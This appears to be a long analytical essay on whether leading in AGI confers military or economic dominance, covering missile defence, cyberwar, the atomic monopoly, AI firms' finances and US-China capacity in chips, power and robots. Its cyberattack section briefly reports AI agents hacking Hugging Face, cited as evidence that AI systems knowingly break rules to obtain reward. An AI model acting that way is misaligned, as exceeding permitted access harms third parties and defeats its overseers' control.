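A defence that stopped nine out of ten missiles would make up for a good deal of failure in the first strike, but no country can stop that many in a large attack. The defender has less than half an hour to track missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also avoid the defence. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo for this purpose, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

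Pimpale expects AI to make missile defence affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always add more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one by the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal.

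Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve by automating intellectual work alone, though Pimpale thinks that automation would be enough. He cites the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If both became free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching their rockets by roughly 70 to 80%.

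Pimpale answers that components are expensive partly because of the engineering and testing that go into them. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may be worth a few thousand. This is a good point about specialised instruments, but it is less convincing for metal and fuel, which matter because his plan involves launching tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit. If the follower had AI that was only slightly worse, its missiles would become cheaper too.

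### Cyberattacks

Hacking requires no factories. In 2026, evaluations showed AI systems getting rapidly better at finding software flaws and carrying out long attacks on simulated networks. AI agents have also attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this hack by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward.

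These results show that AI can break into networks, but not that it could keep control of a country's networks. A simulated network usually has no staff trying to remove the intruder. A real government would disconnect machines, restore backups and repair the flaws, probably with an AI of its own. The Hugging Face incident also suggests that an attacking agent could stray from its target and give away an operation that depended on surprise.

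In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that Perry World House published on 24 November 2025, the political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks that AGI is more likely to outperform people significantly in cyberwar than in any other kind of warfare. But he notes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyberweapons against Ukraine and never came close to disabling the country. He adds that even AGI would have no reliable way into a system that isn't connected to outside networks.

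Isolating computers from outside networks does not fully protect them from cyberattack, but a successful attack may only cause a delay. Around 2010, a program called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a memory stick. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

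A cyberattack on a nuclear power would have to stop a launch order from getting through. In the United States, the network for such orders has more than 150 systems. Winter-Levy thinks an attacker would probably need to be inside the network long before the attack, and the other side might discover this and take it for the start of a nuclear attack. Because of the same risk, the attacker couldn't test its program on the real network, and a replica would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Even cutting off the commanders might not be enough. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which their captains open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

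Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, though blackmail would require approaching many officials, any of whom might report it. Barring brainwashing or blackmail, he expects a cyberattack to disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. Hacking could give an attacker more time to hit submarines and launchers, but it could not replace the satellites, drones and missiles needed to hit them.

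### Drones, better command and conventional war

A leader in AGI might instead use it to win a conventional war, for example over an ally's territory. Weisiger argues that the advantages of being first are easy to overstate here too. He expects AGI to make decisions better and faster than people do, but thinks there are limits to what better and faster decisions can achieve.

Better decisions help less against an enemy who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose a general can attack along either of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin. A defender who can guard only one road will guess wrong half the time, however intelligent it is, unless it can see the coin or spot the troops moving. Weisiger gives the example of the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realised sooner, they could have cut off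 the German army. AGI might have identified the plan as the best gamble available, but it could not have guaranteed that the plan would work.

Faster decisions would be very useful for directing swarms of drones. But in Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jammers and nets, and Weisiger expects any successful new weapon to become the enemy's main target. An army that used AGI well would therefore need constant replacements. If it kept 100,000 drones at the front and lost 5% of them a day, it would need more than 1.8 million new ones a year to maintain its numbers. However good the drones' design and software were, the army would run out within weeks if its suppliers couldn't match its losses.

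Better command and intelligence need less new equipment, since AGI could start with the sensors and radios an army already has. But soldiers have to practise with a new system before they can rely on it, and Weisiger expects early versions to have blind spots an enemy could exploit. Fearon thinks AGI would probably favour the defender, because better surveillance and aim are most dangerous to troops crossing open ground. He also suggests that AGI's most important military effect may be on arms production, where the winner may be the country that can reorganise its industry, whether or not it has the best AI.

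Weisiger's argument is strongest when the lead is short. In Ukraine both sides have similar technology, and each can copy or counter what the other does within months. If AGI and automated factories gave one army a lead of decades, the Gulf War might be a better guide than Ukraine. As Weisiger points out, winning the war might still not be enough. The United States defeated the armies of Iraq and the Taliban within weeks, but couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

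### The American atomic monopoly

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of what a state can do with a revolutionary weapon that no one else has. Physicists could explain how such a bomb might work several years before anyone could build one. The Manhattan Project, which built it, cost about $2 billion, close to 1% of America's yearly GDP at the time. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, mostly construction workers. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, received about 4% of the money. Most of the rest went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced enriched uranium and plutonium.

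AGI could have done much of the work at Los Alamos very quickly, but the United States would still have had to build the plants. AGI might also have recommended centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the process Oak Ridge came to rely on, but somebody would have had to learn how to make thousands of them.

After the Second World War, the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but very few of them. In September 1945 air force planners wanted at least 123. In early 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven, none assembled. American officials knew that the monopoly was temporary. A 1946 State Department document predicts that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time" and urges action before other countries have the bomb.

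The United States tried to use this period to bring atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected its proposal, the Baruch Plan. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes the crises that occurred while the monopoly lasted. In 1947 the United States promised aid to Greece and Turkey when Britain could no longer support them. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, and the Americans and British flew in food and coal.

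The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, less than three years after a civilian commission took over the American programme (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). The monopoly had not persuaded Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan, give up his own programme or leave Eastern Europe. It may have discouraged him from attacking Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would have attacked without it. The bomb's clearest success was Japan's surrender within days of the two attacks, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

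The small stockpile is one explanation for how little the US nuclear monopoly achieved. If that was the main reason, a leader whose AI could quickly mass-produce a new weapon might do much better. But the Soviet Union began the Berlin blockade even though the United States had about 50 bombs.

American leaders' reluctance to use the bomb was probably at least as important. Winter-Levy says that they doubted the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. They had been much less hesitant during the Second World War. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified, in remarks cited by the US Army, that he and his colleagues had always assumed the country would use the bombs if it needed them. A country that led in AGI might therefore gain more from a monopoly than Truman did if it was already at war or cared less about public opinion.

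### Could a short window be enough?

A ruthless leader might need only a few months of superiority. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could create such a window if it improved faster than a rival could adapt. He thinks the United States came closest to having one between the 1960s and the 1980s, when its navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. A window would be most dangerous if it came from better analysis of existing data, because the rival might not know it needed to adapt.

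Tan gives a formula for when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of attacking. The prize for success must then be worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

Suppose a country loses 1 unit by attacking and another 100 if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates. If the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 102 units to justify attacking. At 90% this falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2. So AI could make war much more tempting even if it never made success certain. But the leader would have to trust an estimate of the chance of success that nobody could test. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

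Tan thinks a race to AGI lacks this restraint because the loser would have no second strike. That assumes AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute. A follower with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate, even without AGI.

The follower might also attack first, to stop the leader from getting AGI or using it. In the same volume as Fearon, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies and AI researchers. An open missile attack on another nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Sabotage and hacking are more tempting because the victim may not know whom to blame, which also makes such attacks difficult to deter by threatening retaliation. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use.

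Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would go to war over AI research that looked harmless, especially while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think governments might risk nuclear war if they saw a rival's AI starting to improve itself very rapidly, much as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could turn into such a war.

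Governments' beliefs about AGI could therefore be dangerous even if Fearon is right about what it can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence could break down if a state merely thought its enemy could find its weapons. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. A frightened government might let computers make more decisions, or order its forces to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

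Weisiger thinks wars to prevent AGI should be unlikely if policymakers understand how limited the advantage of being first would be. That understanding would do less to prevent war if the leading country really were building thousands of interceptors and tracking satellites. Its rival would be able to see many of them and, already having missiles of its own, would have to decide whether to act before the defences were ready.

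## Which firms would gain

No company has an army, so a firm that led in AGI would first have to turn its lead into money. Inventors often fail at this. Xerox came up with many of the ideas in Apple's Macintosh, including the mouse and icons, but did badly in office computers. David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why other firms often end up with the profits.

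### Who profits from an innovation

Teece argues that who profits from an innovation depends mainly on how easily competitors can imitate it and on who owns the other assets needed to make and sell it.

An invention is hard to imitate if the law protects it or if the skill behind it is hard to pass on. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals, but competitors can get around many other patents at modest cost. Written instructions are easier to steal than know-how that somebody has to demonstrate.

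The other assets include factories, sales staff and repair services. Some are generic, like most of the machinery for making running shoes, so an inventor who dislikes one supplier's price can go to another. Others are specialised, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its unusual rotary engine. If an invention is easy to copy and one firm has a monopoly on a specialised asset that everybody needs, that firm could in theory take all the profit.

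Something close to this happened to the British company EMI. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was much more complicated than most hospital equipment, and EMI was not set up to provide the training and servicing that hospitals needed. Two competitors, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. The collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company in 1979, the same year that Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize. American regulation had also shrunk the market in 1977, but that affected General Electric too.

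An inventor can do well without factories if the invention is hard to copy. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes for the oil industry. Many petrochemical processes depend on a catalyst, and analysing a sample doesn't reveal how to make it. The inventor can therefore license the process, keep supplying the catalyst, and cut off any customer who breaks the contract.

A laboratory that rents out access to an AI model can cut off its customers, as a catalyst manufacturer can. But customers can use the model's answers to train an imitation, whereas they don't learn how to make a catalyst by using it.

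A close competitor can eliminate most of the profit from having the best model. Suppose, for example, that a model adds $100 million a year to a factory's earnings and costs $10 million to run. If only one laboratory has such a model and many factories want it, the laboratory can charge nearly $100 million. Now suppose a rival offers a model that adds $95 million, costs the same to run and sells for what it costs. The factory would gain $85 million by choosing the rival, so the leader can charge at most $15 million. The leader's profit falls from almost $90 million to $5 million.

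### Laboratories, suppliers and users

On Teece's account, AI laboratories are in a weak position as long as several of them sell similar models and open-weight models are only months behind.

Chipmakers are in a much stronger position. Most of the capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors about this concentration in its IPO prospectus, and added that new factories elsewhere may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. Chip factories are specialised, take years to build and are hard to run.

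Cloud companies, which own the data centres, are easier to replace than TSMC because there are several of them. But some also develop their own AI models, and Teece warns that a partner who controls a vital asset may learn the technology and become a competitor. Anthropic depends on companies like this. Its named computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and four other companies total about $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Some suppliers are also becoming part-owners. In November Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares to business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

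Manufacturers would gain if AI was cheap and their factories were hard to match. If competitors had similar factories and could buy the same AI, prices would fall and most of the gain would go to customers. A maker of turbine blades would therefore probably keep more of the gain than a maker of garden chairs. Skill in manufacturing can matter more than skill in inventing. The American company RCA did most of the work of developing colour television, but American manufacturers didn't get most of the profits because they couldn't compete on production. AGI that could build and run robots would make today's factories easier to match, which would weaken their owners' position.

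Drug companies have patents, experience of clinical trials, and sales staff who visit doctors. Their patents give limited protection because, as Teece notes, a competitor could sometimes change a single molecule and sell a similar drug without infringing. AI would probably make such variants easier to find, which would make trials and marketing more important. But trials are partly a generic asset, because specialist contractors run them for anyone who pays. A laboratory whose AI designed good drugs could hire these contractors, or sell each drug to the highest bidder.

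Governments can also change who profits. Teece points out that a country can stop a foreign inventor from exporting to it or owning factories there, so the inventor can earn money only by licensing the technology to local firms. The country gains most if it is the cheapest place in the world to make the product. If it offers only a domestic market, it can claim a share only of the profits from sales in that market.

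### How secure is the leading laboratory?

Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant differences.

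The seven-week median makes the leading companies look less secure than they were, because the model that took the lead often came from the same company as the one it replaced. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, o1, for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 led for a combined 119 days before GPT-5 Pro took over. Still, close competitors have kept the top position from being safe. OpenAI seems to have had the highest score for most of the first half of 2026, but by June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was only 0.3 points behind. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first on its own index, followed by OpenAI and Meta.

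Competition and better technology have made AI models of a given ability much cheaper to use. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that between November 2022 and October 2024 the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (short pieces of text). This doesn't show that the best model available at any given time got cheaper. But a company that must keep improving its models to avoid such price cuts must also keep paying for research.

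Revenue has grown very quickly anyway. The table's Anthropic figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the same newspaper's account of the revised prospectus. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure. The 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited, as part-year results normally are.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
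|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.6 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | −3.0 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | −8.1 |
| 2026, first quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| 2026, second quarter | 11.6 | 1.0 |
| 2026, third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 |

(Anthropic's net losses are far larger, mainly because securities it had issued to investors rose in value along with the company.)

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Such figures are also unaudited, and are usually a recent month's sales projected over a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, so neither company seems to be far ahead of the other.

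Much of the money goes to suppliers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter loss to renting computing capacity for short periods. This is roughly what Teece would predict for an innovator with close competitors and a scarce input. But Anthropic's operating loss fell from 176% of revenue in 2025 to 3% in the third quarter of 2026, and a company growing this fast may choose to spend its profits on research.

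Customers can also leave easily. They mostly pay for what they use, and five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and says summer may be a slow season. He expects growth to pick up again.

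### What the firms that use AI gain

More firms are using AI, but it is unclear how much they gain from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms that said they used AI in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey counts firms rather than workers or money, so a hairdresser who writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated its paperwork.

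Large companies use AI more than small ones. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). But $100,000 is only 0.001% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, and it could be paying for a trial in one department.

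In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report some effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% among those with revenue above $1 billion. The 37% figure reflects managers' own estimates and doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would not change if the same companies went from gaining 1% to gaining 10%. Still, the results suggest that the number of companies with noticeable gains isn't growing as fast as the use of AI.

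Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured what programmers did instead of asking managers. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users. Some of the extra activity may also have gone into improving each release, which a count of releases would not show.

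These results fit both Teece's account and the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it. None of them measures AGI, which could also do much of the checking and planning.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

So far laboratories have earned most of their money by selling their models. A company that was far enough ahead could instead keep its best system and compete with its former customers by designing drugs or running factories. Teece advises inventors who can't prevent imitation to own the specialised assets if they can afford them. He adds that there is no point in building an asset if an imitator could build it faster and more cheaply.

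In an appendix to his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson asks whether a single company could. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Being the first to automate AI research might give it a temporary lead, which it could extend by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for helpful regulation or sabotaging its rivals. Anthropic already aims to automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

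The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another laboratory caught up. Davidson puts the productive capital of the rest of the world at about $400 trillion, so the company couldn't buy enough of it even by spending $1 trillion a year. Its robots and factories would have to build more robots and factories. Davidson generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of them and has nine months left. The table extends his calculation to slower doubling rates.

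| Time for the company's capital to double | Capital after nine months ($ trillion) | Time needed to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 512 | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | 8 | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 8.6 years |

Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so he bet against the company. He later added that the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI, which made faster doubling more plausible. The target may also be too high, because many of today's buildings and machines would have little use in an economy run by robots. On the other hand, the table assumes that everyone else's capital stays the same.

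Even the first trillion would be difficult. Observer reports that Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. But only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045. At $70.7 billion a year, spending $1 trillion would take about 14 years, and some of the money would go on rent. Investors might offer far more to a company that had AGI and no rival.

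Kokotajlo, in his discussion with Davidson, was more confident that a company could do it. He imagined it selling popular products to pay for raw materials and human labour, which it would use to build robots that could build more robots. It would keep its best AI and sell only the second-best. Other people would have plenty of money, but the company would refuse to sell them anything that might help them compete. In a more extreme version, superintelligent AI would run experiments in perhaps thousands of laboratories at once and develop nanotechnology within three months. Kokotajlo put the chance of this between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%. However, extra laboratories don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

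Antitrust law would probably be too slow to stop such a company. American law allows a monopoly that a firm wins with a better product, and it usually lets a firm choose its customers. It forbids unfair methods of keeping a monopoly, but proving that a firm used them takes years. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. Merger rules work faster, because companies have to notify the government before large acquisitions. These rules might stop the company from buying its rivals' factories, but it could still build its own.

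Governments can also restrict exports within days, as the American government did with Claude Fable 5, and they can take over a factory or cut off its electricity. Davidson thinks a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, since the company's industrial power could become military power. He expects the company to lobby against intervention, warn of economic disruption and try to make the government dependent on its services. The company would have to do this while building hundreds of visible factories. A government might instead support the company, but it would then expect to share control.

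Davidson thinks a company might be better than a country at keeping its technology to itself, because fewer people have to agree. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But an independent trust elects most of the board, so the founders still might not get their way.

The company would also depend on suppliers with monopolies, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait to sell to the runner-up. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, or build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson answered that ASML keeps secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and that its factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build. He thought even a very capable newcomer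 would need many months to replace it. The Dutch government could also block a takeover.

Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest point was that the company might prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for example by sabotage. ASML could then not wait for a second customer. But sabotage would give governments a clear reason to act against the company, particularly if its targets included laboratories in another nuclear-armed country.

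## Who holds the complementary capacity now

The United States has the best AI models and most of the chips that run them. China has the largest manufacturing industry, adds the most electricity generation and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no leading models, but they control steps in chipmaking that the United States and China still depend on. A country that built AGI would also depend on suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, unless it could replace them.

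| | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Every model at the frontier since 2023 | Four to seven months behind for most of 2026 | EU: 6 to 12 months behind (late 2025) |
| Installed AI compute | 72% of the world total | About 10% | EU: about 5% (older, less complete data) |
| Advanced chipmaking | Designs most AI chips, makes few of them | Huawei makes under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Netherlands the machines that print them, South Korea most of the fast memory |
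| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW | EU: about 65 GW of solar, plus wind |
| Manufacturing output (value added, 2024) | $2.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion | EU: $2.7 trillion |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 | EU: about 60,000; Japan: 36,000; South Korea: 30,000 |
| Engineers | Under 200,000 engineering bachelor's degrees a year; most of the top AI researchers | Over 1 million degrees a year; 12% of the top AI researchers | Continental Europe: 8% of the top AI researchers |
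| Research facilities (research spending, 2024) | $1 trillion | $500 billion | EU: $440 billion |
| Firms using AI | 22% (2026) | No comparable survey | EU: 20% (2025) |

The American and Chinese shares of compute come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks where the chips sold since 2022 ended up. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The EU total is calculated from Germany's 41% share of EU robots. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the figures on European AI, chipmaking outside the United States and China, and top AI researchers. The remaining rows use rounded figures from national agencies, the World Bank, Eurostat and the European solar industry.

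The last three rows are the least reliable. Nobody counts laboratories in a comparable way, so the table lists research spending instead, which at market exchange rates understates how much research China's money buys. The EU's survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, while the American one includes them. The researcher figures are from 2022 and count people by where they worked. Graylin writes that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers, which is consistent with the table because many of them emigrate.

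### Chips and the machines that make them

China is furthest behind in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million.

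Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Part of its 2026 output uses foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese memory after that, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as Huawei's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

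As Chinese memory production grows, processors become China's main problem. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, because it can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Only ASML makes them. Negele and colleagues report that the laser alone has 457,329 parts, and that Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build such machines and failed. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own machines before 2030.

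China has more compute than Huawei's output alone provides, because it has also bought and smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips add about 3%, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

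The United States isn't self-sufficient either. It has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so moving even part of this industry took more than four years. A war over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the supply of chips.

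Companies already in the supply chain can expand much faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth is already straining the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks inputs including advanced processors, memory and the packaging that joins them.

### Electricity

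China's electricity consumption grew by about half a trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, roughly as much as Germany uses in a year. Supplying that increase takes 57 gigawatts running day and night. American generation grew by the equivalent of about 14 gigawatts. The table is consistent with Graylin's claim that China builds more new capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. But capacity figures exaggerate China's lead, because much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. China added ten times as much capacity as the United States, but only about four times as much electricity.

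That is still enough to make up for inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Its computers use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. At that rate, all the computing power Nvidia will ship in 2026 would need 48 gigawatts plus cooling. One year's growth in China's electricity supply could roughly cover this, though factories and homes already use that growth. So China could power a huge stock of AI chips if it had them. But Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by only about three-quarters by early 2028.

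American companies can buy the chips they need but often have to wait for a connection to the grid, and large power transformers have recently taken two to three years to arrive. Some companies generate their own power on site with gas turbines, but manufacturers of large turbines have years of orders to fill. Solar farms with batteries can be ready in a year or two, while a nuclear power station takes at least five years, even in China.

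Power is therefore a more temporary obstacle for the United States than chips are for China. A rich American company can pay more for a turbine or build its data centre abroad, while a Chinese company can't legally buy ASML's most advanced type of machine at any price.

### Robots and their parts

Graylin's figure of 54% for China's share of new industrial robots was correct for 2024. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the share rose to 59% in 2025, when China installed nine times as many robots as the United States. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that around 2 million robots work in Chinese factories, about 4.5 times as many as in Japan, the next largest user.

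China also makes many of its own robots. Domestic companies supplied 55% of those it installed in 2025, slightly less than the year before, because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27% and Chinese suppliers' by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The United States has plenty of companies that install robots but few that make them. It imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). An American industrial explosion would therefore probably have to start with robots made by its allies.

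Those allies depend on China for some parts. The motors in a robot usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of these magnets. Elon Musk said soon afterwards that this had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Other countries have rare-earth deposits, but opening a mine and a refinery usually takes years.

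The robot industry's federation forecasts that worldwide installations will rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. At that rate they would take ten years to double. This is a forecast of demand, so it doesn't show how fast manufacturers could expand if AGI suddenly made robots far more useful. But the yearly doublings that Davidson and Binder expect would have to start from factories sized for 7% growth.

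### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. By his calculation, China's average world ranking was about 14th on indicators of innovation but about 47th on indicators of diffusion. He also noted that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial software and robots.

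China now leads in total robot installations, so the point about robots is out of date by that measure. Relative to the workforce, China's lead almost disappears. China has over 100 million manufacturing workers and the United States has under 13 million, and both countries installed roughly three robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers in 2025. China's robots are also concentrated in a few industries, with 72% going to electronics, cars, and metal and machinery, according to Xinhua. Ding's theory is about technology that spreads through most of the economy, and China's robots are still far from doing that.

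Evidence about AI use is just as mixed. By China's official count, 515 million people there used generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier. But Chinese businesses seem to spend much less on AI than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Low revenue doesn't prove low use, because Chinese models are cheap and a firm can run an open-weight model without paying the developer.

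Ding may well be right about the long-term productivity of Chinese dentists, hotels and small workshops. Their productivity matters less in an arms race or an industrial explosion, which would depend on the three industries where China has deployed the most robots. But China's success in those industries doesn't show that it would adopt AGI well elsewhere.

### AI Plus and the Genesis Mission

China's main AI policy promotes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% penetration for smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society.

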